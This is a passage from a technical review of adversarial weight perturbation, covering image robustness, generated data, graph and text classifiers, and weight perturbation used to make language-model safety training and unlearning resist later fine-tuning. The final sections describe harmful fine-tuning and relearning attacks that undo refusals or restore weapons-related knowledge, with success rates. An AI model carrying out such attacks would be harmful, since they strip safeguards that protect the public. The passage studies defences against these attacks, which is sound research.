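The experiments show a more basic problem, which is that a network can be flat simply because it is confident. Walter and colleagues multiplied the last layer's weights by a factor $s$ after training. This multiplies all the scores by $s$, which makes the network more confident but doesn't change the predicted labels, because the highest score stays the highest.

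Suppose there are two classes and one leads by 2 points, which gives it a probability of 88%. With $s = 10$, the lead is 20 points and the probability is almost exactly 100%. The factor $\|w\|^2$ grows a hundredfold, but the sum in $\kappa$ shrinks so much that $\kappa$ falls about 500,000-fold. The network is much flatter by this measure, but every adversarial example still works.

PGD results can hide this completely. An ordinary ResNet-18 had a robust accuracy of 0% under ten-step PGD at 8/255. Scaling it with $s = 100$ raised this to 93%, equal to its clean accuracy, because the gradients became too small for the attack to follow. The adversarial examples made for the original network still fooled the scaled network every time.

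Walter and colleagues also measured sharpness while PGD was attacking an image. Sharpness rose to a peak at the decision boundary, where the network was least certain. It then fell almost to zero as the loss kept rising, so the finished adversarial example lay in a wide, flat region where the network was confidently wrong. They call this region the "Uncanny Valley". Four earlier layers of a wide ResNet showed the same pattern.

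Flatness is still related to robustness close to a clean image. In most of the networks, images with lower sharpness had wider regions around them in which the loss stayed low, although the correlation was weaker on CIFAR-100. These regions were too narrow to stop ordinary attacks. Adversarial training made them about 20 times as wide in a ResNet-18. The trace of the Hessian was similar, at 1.0 compared with 0.6 for ordinary training, so the network was no flatter by this measure.

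These findings apply to the clean loss at single images, whereas AWP flattens the adversarial loss. If the network confidently misclassifies an image within the attack limit, the adversarial loss is high, even though the clean loss at the original image can be low and flat. AWP therefore can't lower its objective just by making the network confident around each clean image.

### What each perturbation contributes

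Zhang and colleagues also tested AWP, so their CIFAR-10 results show the effect of each perturbation with and without the other. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy with an $L_2$ limit of 32/255, followed by clean accuracy in brackets. The weight shift is SAM with $r = 0.4$ in the first row and AWP in the other two.

| Input attack in training | No weight shift | With weight shift |
|---|---|---|
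| None | 31.7% (94.5%) | 51.8% (94.7%) |
| Per pixel, 8/255 | 79.5% (84.5%) | 80.1% (82.0%) |
| $L_2$, 128/255 | 84.8% (89.2%) | 86.3% (89.7%) |

The weight shift adds 20.1 points without an input attack in training, but only 0.6 or 1.5 with one. Against such small attacks, the protection from the two perturbations largely overlaps, and the input attack provides far more. The input attack also causes most of the loss in clean accuracy.

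At the usual input perturbation limit of 8/255, nearly all of the robustness comes from training on the misclassified inputs that the attack finds near each image. A small weight perturbation shared across images could easily miss these inputs. AWP adds one to three points on the standard benchmarks by helping the robustness learned on training images carry over to new ones.

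## Does it still help when there is extra or generated training data?

AWP seems to help less when a network also trains on extra images, and its effect on the strongest current classifiers is unknown. On CIFAR-10, AWP raised AutoAttack accuracy by 3.1 points for TRADES, but by only 0.5 for a method that adds unlabelled photographs. With a million generated images, AWP still improved transformers by 0.9 to 1.6 points. The leading classifiers train on tens or hundreds of millions of generated images, and half a million of them can be enough to stop robust overfitting without AWP.

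### Why more data should leave less to do

The case for flatness rests on a mismatch between the loss surfaces for training images and new images, and more training images bring the two closer together. In the one-dimensional valley used earlier, the squared distance between the two lowest points shrinks on average in proportion to the number of images $n$. The extra loss on new images is then roughly

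$$\frac{1}{2}\,k\,\frac{s^2}{n}$$

where $k$ is the curvature and $s$ reflects how much individual images differ. In the earlier example with a curvature of 100, the extra loss was 0.5. Eleven times as many images would cut it to 0.045. Halving the curvature saves 0.25 in the first case and only 0.023 in the second.

This assumes that the extra images resemble the original ones and have correct labels. Unlabelled and generated images only partly meet these conditions, so the real reduction is probably smaller.

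AWP's drawback doesn't shrink in the same way. The weight shift makes the training images harder to fit, and a network learning millions of images has little spare capacity.

### Unlabelled photographs and pre-training

Robust self-training (RST), which Carmon and colleagues introduced in 2019, adds 500,000 unlabelled photographs to the 50,000 labelled images of CIFAR-10. An ordinary network predicts a label, called a pseudo-label, for each unlabelled image, and a second network trains adversarially on both sets:

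$$\rho^{\mathrm{RST}}(w) = \rho^{\mathrm{labelled}}(w) + \lambda\,\rho^{\mathrm{unlabelled}}(w)$$

The factor $\lambda$ sets the influence of the unlabelled images. Both terms use the TRADES loss, which limits the harm from wrong pseudo-labels because its KL term ignores the label.

Pre-training is another way to use extra data. The network first trains adversarially on a larger image collection, then on CIFAR-10 for 50 epochs at a low learning rate.

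*Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* reports results for both methods on a WRN-28-10. Each cell gives the accuracy without AWP, then with it.

| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD-20 | SPSA | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 87.89% → 88.33% | 63.27% → 66.34% | 57.37% → 61.40% | 62.55% → 65.55% | 54.92% → 57.39% |
| RST | 89.69% → 88.25% | 69.60% → 67.94% | 62.60% → 63.73% | 67.60% → 68.72% | 59.53% → 60.05% |

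AWP raises accuracy under AutoAttack by 2.5 points with pre-training, almost as much as the 3.1 points for TRADES without extra data. That makes sense, because the fine-tuning stage uses only the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images and can still overfit them. In RST, the extra images contribute to the loss throughout training, and AWP adds only 0.5 points while lowering clean accuracy by 1.4. RST is the only one of the paper's five methods for which AWP lowers clean accuracy by more than it raises accuracy under AutoAttack.

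The network's size doesn't explain the small gain, since Kim and colleagues' benchmark lists a 3.0-point gain for TRADES on the same WRN-28-10 without extra data.

For TRADES, pre-training and RST, Wu and colleagues apparently compared their AWP networks with models that other people had trained, so other details of training may account for part of each difference. Their AutoAttack scores without AWP match, to the hundredth of a point, those that RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, lists for the original teams' models. Several groups have since found that AWP improves TRADES by about three points, but the RST result has less support. When Yu and colleagues trained RST with AWP, they reached 59.80%, only 0.3 points above the original RST model.

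### Images from diffusion models

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and it can generate a new image by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. In *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021), Rebuffi and colleagues used generators trained only on the original images, and combined the generated images with stronger data augmentation. Their WRN-70-16, a very large Wide ResNet, reached 64.20% on CIFAR-10. An earlier model of the same size had scored 57.14% without extra data and 65.87% with additional unlabelled photographs.

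Generated images and augmentation together gave about four fifths of the benefit of real photographs, even though the generator was trained on no new data. Presumably they help because the classifier trains on many plausible variations and can't memorize them all.

Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, replaced the generator with a newer diffusion model. They produced a million CIFAR-10 images in three steps.

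1. The diffusion model generates 500,000 images for each of the ten classes, so each image's label is known from the start.
2. An ordinary classifier scores all five million, and the best 20% in each class go into the training set.
3. Adversarial training with TRADES and weight averaging draws 30% of its images from the original set and 70% from the generated one.

Generated data doesn't lengthen training, because an epoch still contains 50,000 images, but generating it takes extra computation. With a million generated images, 800 epochs and the same batch size, a WRN-28-10 reached 63.96%, compared with 60.73% for Rebuffi and colleagues. The gain from a better generator is about as large as AWP's usual gain for TRADES.

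Better generated images improve robust accuracy up to a point. Wang and colleagues measured image quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower when they are more alike. Images made in five denoising steps had an FID of 35.5, and training with them gave a robust accuracy of 57.8%. With 20 steps, the FID fell to 1.8 and robust accuracy rose to 63.4%. Further steps brought no improvement.

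The generator's own training data can matter even more. On Tiny ImageNet, a WRN-28-10 scored 21.6% without generated images. A million images from a generator trained only on Tiny ImageNet raised this to 23.4%, while a generator trained on the much larger ImageNet raised it to 31.3%. AWP may have more to contribute when generated images help only a little, as they did with the first generator.

### How generated images stop robust overfitting

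Wang and colleagues trained WRN-28-10 networks on CIFAR-10 for 400 epochs with different amounts of generated data, using weight averaging for all of them. They measured the networks' accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Generated images | Best epoch | Robust, best | Robust, last | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 54.37% | 45.29% | 9.08 |
| 50,000 | 171 | 55.71% | 48.85% | 6.86 |
| 100,000 | 274 | 58.85% | 53.42% | 5.43 |
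| 200,000 | 365 | 59.91% | 59.11% | 0.80 |
| 500,000 | 395 | 62.76% | 62.77% | −0.01 |
| 1 million | 394 | 63.35% | 63.50% | −0.15 |
| 50 million | 395 | 64.53% | 64.51% | 0.02 |

With 200,000 generated images, robustness drops late in training by about as much as it did with AWP in the original CIFAR-10 experiments, and with 500,000 the drop disappears. The best checkpoint also improves by more than eight points. AWP's largest benefit, reducing this drop, is therefore no longer needed at this scale.

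As the generated set grew, accuracy on the training data fell and accuracy on the test images rose, which narrowed the gap between them. AWP has the same two effects, but it mostly lowers training accuracy.

Increasing the number of generated images beyond a million helps only a little, partly because the training runs are too short to make full use of a larger set. A run of 400 epochs with 35,000 generated images per epoch draws 14 million images in total. That is enough to use each image in a set of one million about 14 times, but most images in a set of 50 million are never used.

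Longer training makes better use of a large training set. With 20 million generated images and a larger batch size, robust accuracy at the end of training rose from 63.8% after 400 epochs to 65.6% after 800 and 67.3% after 2,400. Without generated images, training for 800 epochs instead of 400 lowered the best result from 54.6% to 53.1%. The networks trained with generated data were still learning when training stopped, so they underfit the data, and AWP tends to make underfitting worse.

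Augmentation beyond ordinary crops and flips, another remedy for overfitting, had already stopped helping at a million generated images. IDBH, which roughly matched AWP on a small network, reached 63.24% robust accuracy, compared with 63.35% for crops and flips, and AutoAugment was half a point worse than crops and flips. Label smoothing still helped, raising robust accuracy from 62.83% to 63.35%. AWP could stop helping, as the augmentations did, or keep helping, as label smoothing did.

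### The leading classifiers since 2020

In 2020, RST with AWP ranked first on the AutoAttack leaderboard among methods that used extra data. By April 2026, it was 33rd on RobustBench. The table lists the main CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 results from that period, with the best-known robust accuracy under the per-pixel limit of 8/255. The weights column shows which results used AWP or weight averaging.

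| Year and training | Network | Added images | Weights | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, TRADES | WRN-34-10 | none | AWP | 56.17% | 28.86% |
| 2020, larger network | WRN-70-16 | none | averaging | 57.14% | 30.03% |
| 2020, larger network | WRN-70-16 | unlabelled photographs | averaging | 65.87% | 36.88% |
| 2021, Rebuffi and colleagues | WRN-70-16 | 1 million generated | averaging | 64.20% | 34.64% |
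| 2021, Gowal and colleagues | WRN-70-16 | 100 million generated | averaging | 66.10% | – |
| 2023, Wang and colleagues | WRN-70-16 | 50 million generated | averaging | 70.69% | 42.66% |
| 2024, modified TRADES | WRN-34-10 | none | AWP | 57.09% | 31.91% |
| 2024, modified TRADES | WRN-28-10 | 20 million (CIFAR-10) or 50 million (CIFAR-100) generated | averaging | 67.73% | 39.18% |
| 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues | WRN-94-16 | 300 million generated | not listed | 73.71% | – |

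In April 2026, the top model on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard was the one trained with 300 million generated images, from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) by Bartoldson and colleagues. Its leaderboard entry doesn't mention AWP or weight averaging. On CIFAR-100, the 2023 model by Wang and colleagues still ranked first. Neither leaderboard had an entry from 2025 or 2026, though stronger models may exist that aren't listed.

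Even AutoAttack can overestimate robustness, as it does for the second-ranked model on CIFAR-10. That model is the 2024 leader with a filtering operation added after training. Its accuracy under AutoAttack is 75.28%, which would rank it first. An attack that replaces the filtering operation with a smoother one when computing gradients lowers its accuracy to 73.10%, below that of the unmodified model.

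The modified TRADES in the table changes the KL term of the loss. Its developers used AWP when they trained without generated images. With generated images, they followed the recipe of Wang and colleagues, which has weight averaging but no AWP, and changed only the loss. This kept the comparison with the earlier model fair, so the absence of AWP isn't evidence that it had stopped helping.

The leaderboard doesn't isolate AWP's effect, because the models also differ in data, size and training length. Size alone makes a large difference. With 100 million generated images, Gowal and colleagues' PreAct ResNet-18 scored 58.50%, their WRN-28-10 scored 63.38% and their WRN-70-16 scored 66.10%. Even the smallest of these scored higher than the much larger network trained with TRADES and AWP without added images.

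According to *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), robustness on CIFAR-10 rises with network and data size but levels off near 90%. One reason is that some attacks within the allowed perturbation size change an image so much that people also misclassify it. A network can't usefully learn the original label for such an image, and flattening the loss wouldn't help.

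### Switching AWP on and off with generated images

A controlled test has to change only AWP and keep the generated images, network and training length fixed. The trace-penalty experiments of Wang, Ding and colleagues come close, since all their CIFAR networks trained on a million generated images. AWP added 0.9 to 1.6 points in those runs.

AWP can therefore still help when there are twenty generated images for every original one. But the models tested were large pretrained transformers, and the test used only two of AutoAttack's attacks. There were also no matching runs without generated images, so the results don't show whether adding those images reduced the gain from AWP.

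The effect is harder to predict for the convolutional networks at the top of the leaderboard. In their 2023 experiments, Wang and colleagues varied the amount and quality of generated data, the augmentation, batch size, label smoothing, training length and the TRADES trade-off factor, but not AWP. Their recipe already includes weight averaging, and AWP added only 0.6 points on average to networks with weight averaging, even without generated images. I expect a smaller gain here, and perhaps a loss at the usual perturbation size.

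Even a small gain could be worthwhile, because AWP adds only about 8% to training time. Using that time for more epochs instead would gain little. With 20 million generated images, doubling training from 400 to 800 epochs gained 1.8 points, so 8% more epochs would gain about 0.2 points if equal percentage increases in epochs within that range brought equal gains. The same calculation gives less than 0.1 points between 1,200 and 2,400 epochs.

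It is also unclear how network size and training length would change AWP's gain with generated data. Without added images, AWP helped wide networks at least as much as small ones. A larger network can memorize more of its training set, and longer training gives it more chances to do so, which could bring back the overfitting that AWP helps prevent. However, in the 2,400-epoch run on a WRN-28-10, the best and last checkpoints differed by only 0.01 points.

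A direct test would be feasible. When Wang and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 five times with a million generated images, the standard deviation of its AutoAttack accuracy was only 0.12 points, so a few runs with and without AWP could detect a difference of half a point. Repeating them with 200,000 and 20 million images, at both 400 and 2,400 epochs, would separate the effect of more data from that of longer training. The test should include a perturbation size well below 0.005, since all but very small weight shifts may harm a network that already underfits.

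## Does it help on graphs and in text classifiers?

Weight perturbation helps on graphs and in text classifiers, but the gains are mostly small. On two standard citation graphs, it raises accuracy by about one percentage point, with or without an attack. In text classifiers, AWP adds about two points under word-swap attacks when combined with one form of adversarial training, but its effects are mixed when combined with another. None of these experiments measured the robust generalization gap.

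### What an attacker can change

Words and links can't change by tiny amounts the way pixel values can. A text classifier first turns each word into an embedding, a list of numbers that the later layers process. Adversarial training on text usually shifts the embeddings along the gradient, much as PGD shifts pixels. But a real attacker has to swap whole words, and a synonym's embedding may lie well outside the region that the training attack covered. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, which replaces words with synonyms until the predicted label changes. It succeeded against BERT, a language model pretrained on large amounts of text and then fine-tuned for particular tasks.

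A graph consists of nodes connected by edges, such as papers connected by citations. In each layer, a graph neural network typically averages each node's features with those of its neighbours and multiplies the result by a weight matrix. Attackers add or remove edges to give nodes misleading neighbours. An evasion attack does this after training, while a poisoning attack does it before training so the network learns from the altered graph.

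### Why large weight shifts break a graph network

Wu, Bojchevski and Huang (2022), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Improves Generalization in Graph Neural Networks*, perturbed the weights but not the graph. The perturbation therefore increases the loss on clean data, as in SAM, but its size is limited relative to each layer's weights, as in AWP.

Small weight perturbations barely changed the accuracy of a two-layer graph convolutional network (GCN) on the citation graph Cora. Accuracy was 84.23% with $\gamma = 0.1$, twenty times the usual value for images, and 84.14% with no perturbation. With $\gamma = 0.5$, it fell to 41%.

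Wu, Bojchevski and Huang attribute the collapse to vanishing gradients. A shift can multiply a layer's norm by up to $1+\gamma$, so with $\gamma = 1$ the scores of a two-layer network can grow fourfold. If one class's score far exceeds the others, its probability is almost exactly 1 and the gradient is close to zero.

This explanation seems incomplete, because the cross-entropy gradient vanishes only when the network is confident and right, and the shift pushes it toward wrong answers. The objective also fails once $\gamma$ reaches 1, because the allowed shifts then include $v = -w$, which sets the weights to zero and erases all information about the input. No network's worst-case loss can then be lower than that of a constant guess, so minimizing it doesn't require learning anything better. But this doesn't explain the collapse at 0.5.

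They propose two remedies. Truncated AWP shifts only some layers, in practice the first. Weighted AWP mixes the shifted and unshifted losses:

$$\lambda L(w+v) + (1-\lambda)L(w) = L(w) + \lambda\big[L(w+v) - L(w)\big]$$

The factor $\lambda$ controls how strongly training favors flatness, and the original AWP has no such setting. The unshifted loss also provides a useful gradient when the shifted loss doesn't. The table shows clean accuracy on Cora, with $\lambda = 0.5$ for weighting alone and 0.7 for the combination.

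| Perturbation size $\gamma$ | Plain AWP | Truncated | Weighted | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 84.23% | 84.23% | 84.20% | 84.15% |
| 0.5 | 41.19% | 82.45% | 84.63% | 85.00% |
| 1 | 29.18% | 60.29% | 84.32% | 85.16% |
| 2.5 | 29.18% | 29.51% | 83.98% | 84.99% |
| 5 | 29.18% | 29.19% | 83.62% | 84.66% |

Weighting prevents the collapse, while truncation alone only delays it. The repeated 29.18% is probably the score for giving every node the same label. Shifting the last layer instead of the first never raised accuracy above 84.2%, and computing the shift in five steps instead of one did not help.

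### Clean and attacked accuracy on graphs

The main experiments used two citation graphs, Cora (2,708 papers) and Citeseer (3,327 papers), and Polblogs, a graph of 1,222 political blogs, with labels for 10% of the nodes. The combined method raised the clean accuracy of three architectures by 0.6 to 1.1 points on the citation graphs and by 0.2 points on Polblogs.

The gains on the citation graphs are larger than chance would explain. Each average covers 200 runs, with 10 random starts on each of 20 random node splits, and the standard deviation between runs was 0.4 to 1.4 points. Even if only the 20 splits count as independent, the GCN's gain is about six standard errors on Cora and nearly three on Citeseer. On Polblogs the gain is only about one standard error, although it was significant in the paper's own test.

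There is less evidence for a separate gain in robustness. The next table gives the GCN's accuracy with and without weight perturbation after poisoning attacks that could change 5% of the edges. The graph version of PGD uses the gradient to choose which edges to change, and Metattack uses meta-learning to account for the network's training.

| Graph | No attack | PGD | Metattack |
|---|---|---|---|
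| Cora | 83.73% → 84.66% | 81.26% → 82.66% | 78.61% → 79.05% |
| Citeseer | 73.03% → 74.01% | 72.04% → 73.73% | 69.20% → 70.50% |
| Polblogs | 95.06% → 95.20% | 85.18% → 85.73% | 79.74% → 80.72% |

On the citation graphs, most of the accuracy that weight perturbation adds under attack also appears when there is no attack. It reduces the accuracy lost to the attack by 0.3 to 0.8 points in five of the six comparisons. In the sixth, Metattack on Cora, the loss grows from 5.1 to 5.6 points. The best evidence of added robustness comes from Polblogs. When PGD changed 10% of that graph's edges after training, weight perturbation raised accuracy from 72.9% to 75.1%, far more than it did on the clean graph.

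Wu, Bojchevski and Huang also computed guaranteed robustness with randomized smoothing, which takes a majority vote over randomly altered copies of the graph. The guarantees improved for changes to node features but not to edges. This may be because a shift in the first layer's weights can imitate a change in the features, as shown earlier for input shifts, whereas a changed edge alters the averaging in every layer.

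The paper's theoretical argument has the same weakness as the one for images. It derives a PAC-Bayesian bound for nodes, which aren't independent of each other. For a GCN with about 92,000 weights, 270 labelled nodes and a weight shift as long as the weight vector, the bound's complexity term is about 2,000. The paper also uses "generalization gap" to mean the rise in training loss under the worst weight shift, so its plots of that quantity don't compare training and test data.

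### Shifting node features as well

*CAP* (Xue, Guo and colleagues, 2021) added an input attack on node features instead of edges. After a period of ordinary training, it shifts the weights in most epochs and the features in the rest. Because it never shifts both at once, it still computes the weight shift from the loss on clean inputs.

Weight perturbation alone did not reliably improve the test score. In six comparisons, covering two architectures and three graphs, it raised the score by 0.8 to 0.9 points in two cases and changed it by at most 0.2 points in the other four. Each result is an average of ten runs, with standard deviations of up to 1.25 points, so those four changes are indistinguishable from chance. The full method improved all six scores, by 0.4 to 1.6 points.

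Xue and colleagues compared training and test accuracy on Pubmed, a larger citation graph, and found a smaller gap with their method, but only on clean data. Their robustness test added Gaussian noise to the node features, which is much weaker than an attack. A method that perturbs only features withstood the noise better than theirs did.

More recent graph research has turned to SAM. *Fast Graph Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Enhancing and Accelerating Few-Shot Node Classification* (2024) applies it to classes with only a few labelled nodes. *Sharpness-aware Federated Graph Learning* (2025) applies it to training across several data owners. *Rethinking Graph Generalization through the Lens of Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) also studies SAM on graphs. A closer counterpart to AWP for images would attack the edges anew at each training step and compute the weight perturbation on the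 attacked graph. Neither the 2021 nor the 2022 method does this.

### DropAttack

Ni, Li and Kao (2021), in *DropAttack*, perturbed both word embeddings and weights, but in separate loss terms:

$$L(w, x) + L(w,\, x + M_x r_x) + L(w + M_w r_w,\, x)$$

Here $r_x$ and $r_w$ are shifts along the gradient. The random masks $M_x$ and $M_w$ keep each entry of a shift with a fixed probability, usually 0.5 to 0.7, and set the rest to zero. The weight shift again acts on clean inputs.

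They tested recurrent networks, which read a text word by word, and measured only clean accuracy. The tasks were judging whether film reviews are positive (IMDB), detecting rumours on Twitter (PHEME) and sorting news by topic (AG News).

| Data set | Ordinary training | Embeddings perturbed | Embeddings and weights perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 88.12% | 89.76% | 90.36% |
| PHEME | 84.08% | 85.75% | 87.15% |
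| AG News | 91.87% | 93.35% | 93.37% |

Most of the gain on IMDB and AG News comes from perturbing the embeddings. Perturbing the weights as well adds 1.4 points of accuracy on PHEME, but that is only about nine of the 637 test tweets. Ni and colleagues also report the F1 score because PHEME's two classes are unequal in size, and it was 81.3 with or without weight perturbation.

The results are averages of five runs, reported without standard deviations. The choice of which weights to perturb changes accuracy by more than the reported gain. On IMDB, perturbing only the weights that carry information from one word to the next lowered accuracy to 86.6%, while perturbing only those that read the current word raised it to 89.8%. On PHEME, the effects were reversed. The last column gives the best accuracy from several combinations for each data set, so part of the small advantage of perturbing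 weights may come from this tuning.

### AWP in BERT classifiers

Xu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Weight Perturbation as Defense against Adversarial Word Substitutions*, ran the closest test of AWP on text. In preliminary experiments, existing weight perturbation methods trained slowly and gave poorer robustness, so the researchers combined weight shifts with attacks on the embeddings. Each step shifted a layer's weights by 0.001% of their norm, 500 times less than AWP's usual limit for images.

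They fine-tuned BERT on AG News, IMDB and SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews. The baselines were PGD on the embeddings and FreeLB++, a version of FreeLB. FreeLB averages the weight gradients from all the attack steps. The table gives accuracy under attack, averaged over TextFooler and two similar attacks, each run with and without extra limits on how much it could change the text.

| Data set | Ordinary | PGD | PGD with AWP | FreeLB++ | FreeLB with AWP | MAWP |
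|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 18.6% | 22.5% | 22.3% | 25.5% | 27.5% | 35.4% |
| AG News | 27.2% | 43.8% | 42.3% | 43.6% | 45.8% | 45.7% |
| IMDB | 18.9% | 22.6% | 27.9% | 30.4% | 32.1% | 41.6% |

With PGD, AWP helps on IMDB, slightly hurts on AG News and makes no difference on SST-2. With FreeLB, it scores 1.7 to 2.2 points higher on all three, but the baseline is a modified version of FreeLB, so AWP isn't the only difference. Clean accuracy changes by less than a point in every case.

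Xu and colleagues averaged three runs and gave no standard deviations. They attacked 1,000 test texts, so an accuracy near 30% has a standard error of about 1.5 points from sampling alone. The gains of about two points are therefore uncertain, although FreeLB with AWP was ahead in 15 of the 18 comparisons.

MAWP, the paper's own method, gains about ten points over FreeLB++ on SST-2 and IMDB, too much to be due to chance. But some of the gain may come from faster training, because MAWP also changes the weight update. It adds up the loss-raising weight shifts from the attack steps, combines the total with shifts carried over from earlier batches, and subtracts the result from the weights, which amounts to an extra step toward lower loss. On SST-2, a variant that based the extra step on the current batch alone was also more robust than FreeLB with AWP, but took more epochs than MAWP to reach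 the same robustness.

### Use in competitions

AWP is popular on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions. sblaizerwize's *A Journey Through Kaggle Text Data Competitions From 2021 to 2023* lists it among four main techniques behind successful entries. Weights & Biases' *How To Build an Efficient NLP Model*, a competitor's account, describes a text model trained with AWP that helped a team finish seventh overall and second for efficiency.

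*A Semantic Alignment System for Multilingual Query-Product Retrieval* (2022) describes a system that combined AWP with an embedding attack and ranked first in a competition to match products to search queries. *Automated Essay Scoring in Argumentative Writing* (2023) reports applying AWP to DeBERTa, a successor to BERT, whenever the training loss fell below a set threshold.

These examples show that practitioners find AWP worth using, but not how much it contributes. The competition entries combined it with several other techniques, such as weight averaging and distillation, and competitors have more reason to write about methods that worked. They were aiming for higher accuracy on ordinary text, so the rankings provide no evidence about robustness.

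### Robust overfitting in text classifiers

In *Exploring Robust Overfitting for Pre-trained Language Models*, Zhu and Rao (2023) found that BERT also suffers from robust overfitting, the problem AWP addresses in image classifiers. With three forms of adversarial training on SST-2, the loss on attacked training texts fell almost to zero within a few epochs, while the loss on attacked test texts kept rising for most of 100 epochs. They attribute this to memorization.

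Weight decay and dropout, which switches off random units during training, did little unless they were strong enough to damage robust accuracy. Flooding worked better. It replaces the loss $L$ with $|L-b|+b$, so with $b = 0.1$ training raises the loss whenever it drops below 0.1. Weight perturbation based on low-loss images has a similar effect in image classifiers.

The training curves of Xu and colleagues suggest that AWP could also help text classifiers. Over 40 epochs on SST-2, the FreeLB++ network clearly lost robustness to TextFooler near the end, while FreeLB with AWP was still improving after 35 epochs. But the curves cover only test accuracy on one data set, so they don't show whether AWP also reduced robustness on the training texts, as it does on images.

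## What does weight perturbation achieve in the fine-tuning of large language models?

Weight perturbation makes a language model's safety training harder to undo, but an attacker who fine-tunes the model for longer can still undo much of it. It also improves accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning by about one point in the reported comparisons. Its value against adversarial prompts is largely untested, because hardly any published studies seem to perturb a language model's weights and inputs together, as AWP does for images.

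Fine-tuning can teach a pretrained model a task or train it to refuse harmful requests. When the aim is accuracy, perturbing the weights acts as a regularizer, as in SAM. Adversarial prompts alter the model's input, so perturbing the weights could help against them only indirectly, by helping the resistance learned in training generalize to new prompts.

The third aim is safety that survives later fine-tuning. Anyone who downloads a model can retrain it, and customers of a fine-tuning service can upload harmful examples. Both attacks change the model's weights, so perturbing the weights during training simulates them, much as PGD simulates an attacker who alters images.

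### Three objectives beside AWP's

*Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* (Fan, Jia and colleagues, 2025) applied SAM to unlearning, which trains a model to lose chosen knowledge and keep the rest. *Booster* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) protected a model's refusals against harmful examples in customers' data. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduced TAR, which simulates whole fine-tuning attacks during training.

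| Method | What training minimizes | Where the shift leads |
|---|---|---|
| AWP | $\max_v \rho(w+v)$ | higher adversarial loss |
| Sharpness-aware unlearning | $\max_v L_{\text{forget}}(w+v) + \lambda L_{\text{keep}}(w)$ | recovered knowledge |
| Booster | $L_{\text{safe}}(w) + \lambda\,[L_{\text{harm}}(w) - L_{\text{harm}}(w - \alpha \hat g)]$ | likelier harmful answers |
| TAR | $\lambda_1\,\mathbb{E}\,[L_{\text{resist}}(w + v_{\text{attack}})] + \lambda_2 L_{\text{keep}}(w)$ | the end of a simulated attack |

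$L_{\text{forget}}$ is low when the model has lost the knowledge, and $L_{\text{keep}}$ is low when its other abilities are intact. $L_{\text{safe}}$ is the loss on refusals, $L_{\text{harm}}$ is the loss on harmful answers, and $\hat g$ is the gradient of $L_{\text{harm}}$ scaled to length 1. $L_{\text{resist}}$ is low when the attacked model is still safe.

None of the three new methods alters the inputs. They also compute the loss for desired behaviour at the original weights, whereas AWP computes its whole loss at the perturbed weights.

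### Unlearning that resists relearning

Fan and colleagues used Zephyr-7B-beta, a model with about 7 billion weights, and the biology part of WMDP, a multiple-choice test of expert knowledge related to weapons. Guessing scores 25%. They applied unlearning to the model with negative preference optimization (NPO), which trains it away from its old answers, then attacked it by fine-tuning it on a few examples of the forgotten material. The table gives test accuracy, so lower is better. In the first three attack columns, fine-tuning made one pass through the examples.

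| Unlearning method | Before attack | 20 examples | 40 examples | 60 examples | 20 examples, 3 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 26% | 43% | 61% | 63% | 63% |
| NPO with SAM | 26% | 30% | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| NPO with random noise | 26% | 35% | 50% | 59% | 58% |
| NPO with weight averaging | 26% | 31% | 55% | 60% | 57% |

SAM gives the best protection, but training on 60 examples still restores most of the lost knowledge. Random noise, which added almost nothing in adversarial training on images, helps much more here and equals SAM at 40 examples. SAM's lead is clearest against repeated passes over the same 20 examples. SAM lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 44% to 42%.

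The weight perturbation used in training is much smaller than the change a real attack makes to the weights. Fan and colleagues limited its length to 0.01, and a limit of 0.1 already interfered with unlearning. With Adam, an early update moves each weight by roughly the learning rate, so at a rate of 0.00001 a single update of 7 billion weights has a length of about 0.8, or 80 times the 0.01 limit. Since the perturbation is too small to cover the full distance of an attack, SAM more likely protects the model by flattening the loss around the weights where the attack begins, which slows the first updates.

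The number of layers changed matters as well as the distance. RMU, another unlearning method, changes only three layers. SAM also made RMU more resistant to attack, but RMU with SAM was still less resistant than NPO with SAM. Fan and colleagues suggest that this is because the attacker can change every layer.

### Booster and the harmful loss

Booster's penalty is the drop in harmful loss after one simulated step of harmful fine-tuning. To first order,

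$$L_{\text{harm}}(w) - L_{\text{harm}}(w - \alpha \hat g) \approx \alpha\,\|\nabla L_{\text{harm}}(w)\|$$

so Booster penalizes a gradient norm, as AWP does. The difference is that AWP wants a flat region where the loss is low, while Booster needs one where the harmful loss is high. Its penalty alone can't tell the two apart, since the gradient is also small in a model that already gives harmful answers fluently. Only $L_{\text{safe}}$ keeps the model refusing.

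In the experiments, the defence was sensitive to that balance. With the default $\lambda = 5$, 8.3% of the model's answers to harmful requests were harmful after an attack. With $\lambda = 100$, the figure was 77.2%, worse than with no defence. Raising the step size $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.5 was almost as damaging.

Huang and colleagues trained Llama2-7B to refuse, then fine-tuned it on a sentiment task with harmful examples making up 10% of the data. A moderation model judged the answers. With batches of 10 and 20 passes through the data, the attack made the following numbers of updates:

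| Fine-tuning examples | Updates | Harmful answers, ordinary training | Harmful answers, Booster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1,000 | 13.6% | 3.8% |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 33.7% | 8.3% |
| 1,500 | 3,000 | 63.9% | 20.1% |
| 2,000 | 4,000 | 74.0% | 33.6% |
| 2,500 | 5,000 | 75.3% | 50.9% |

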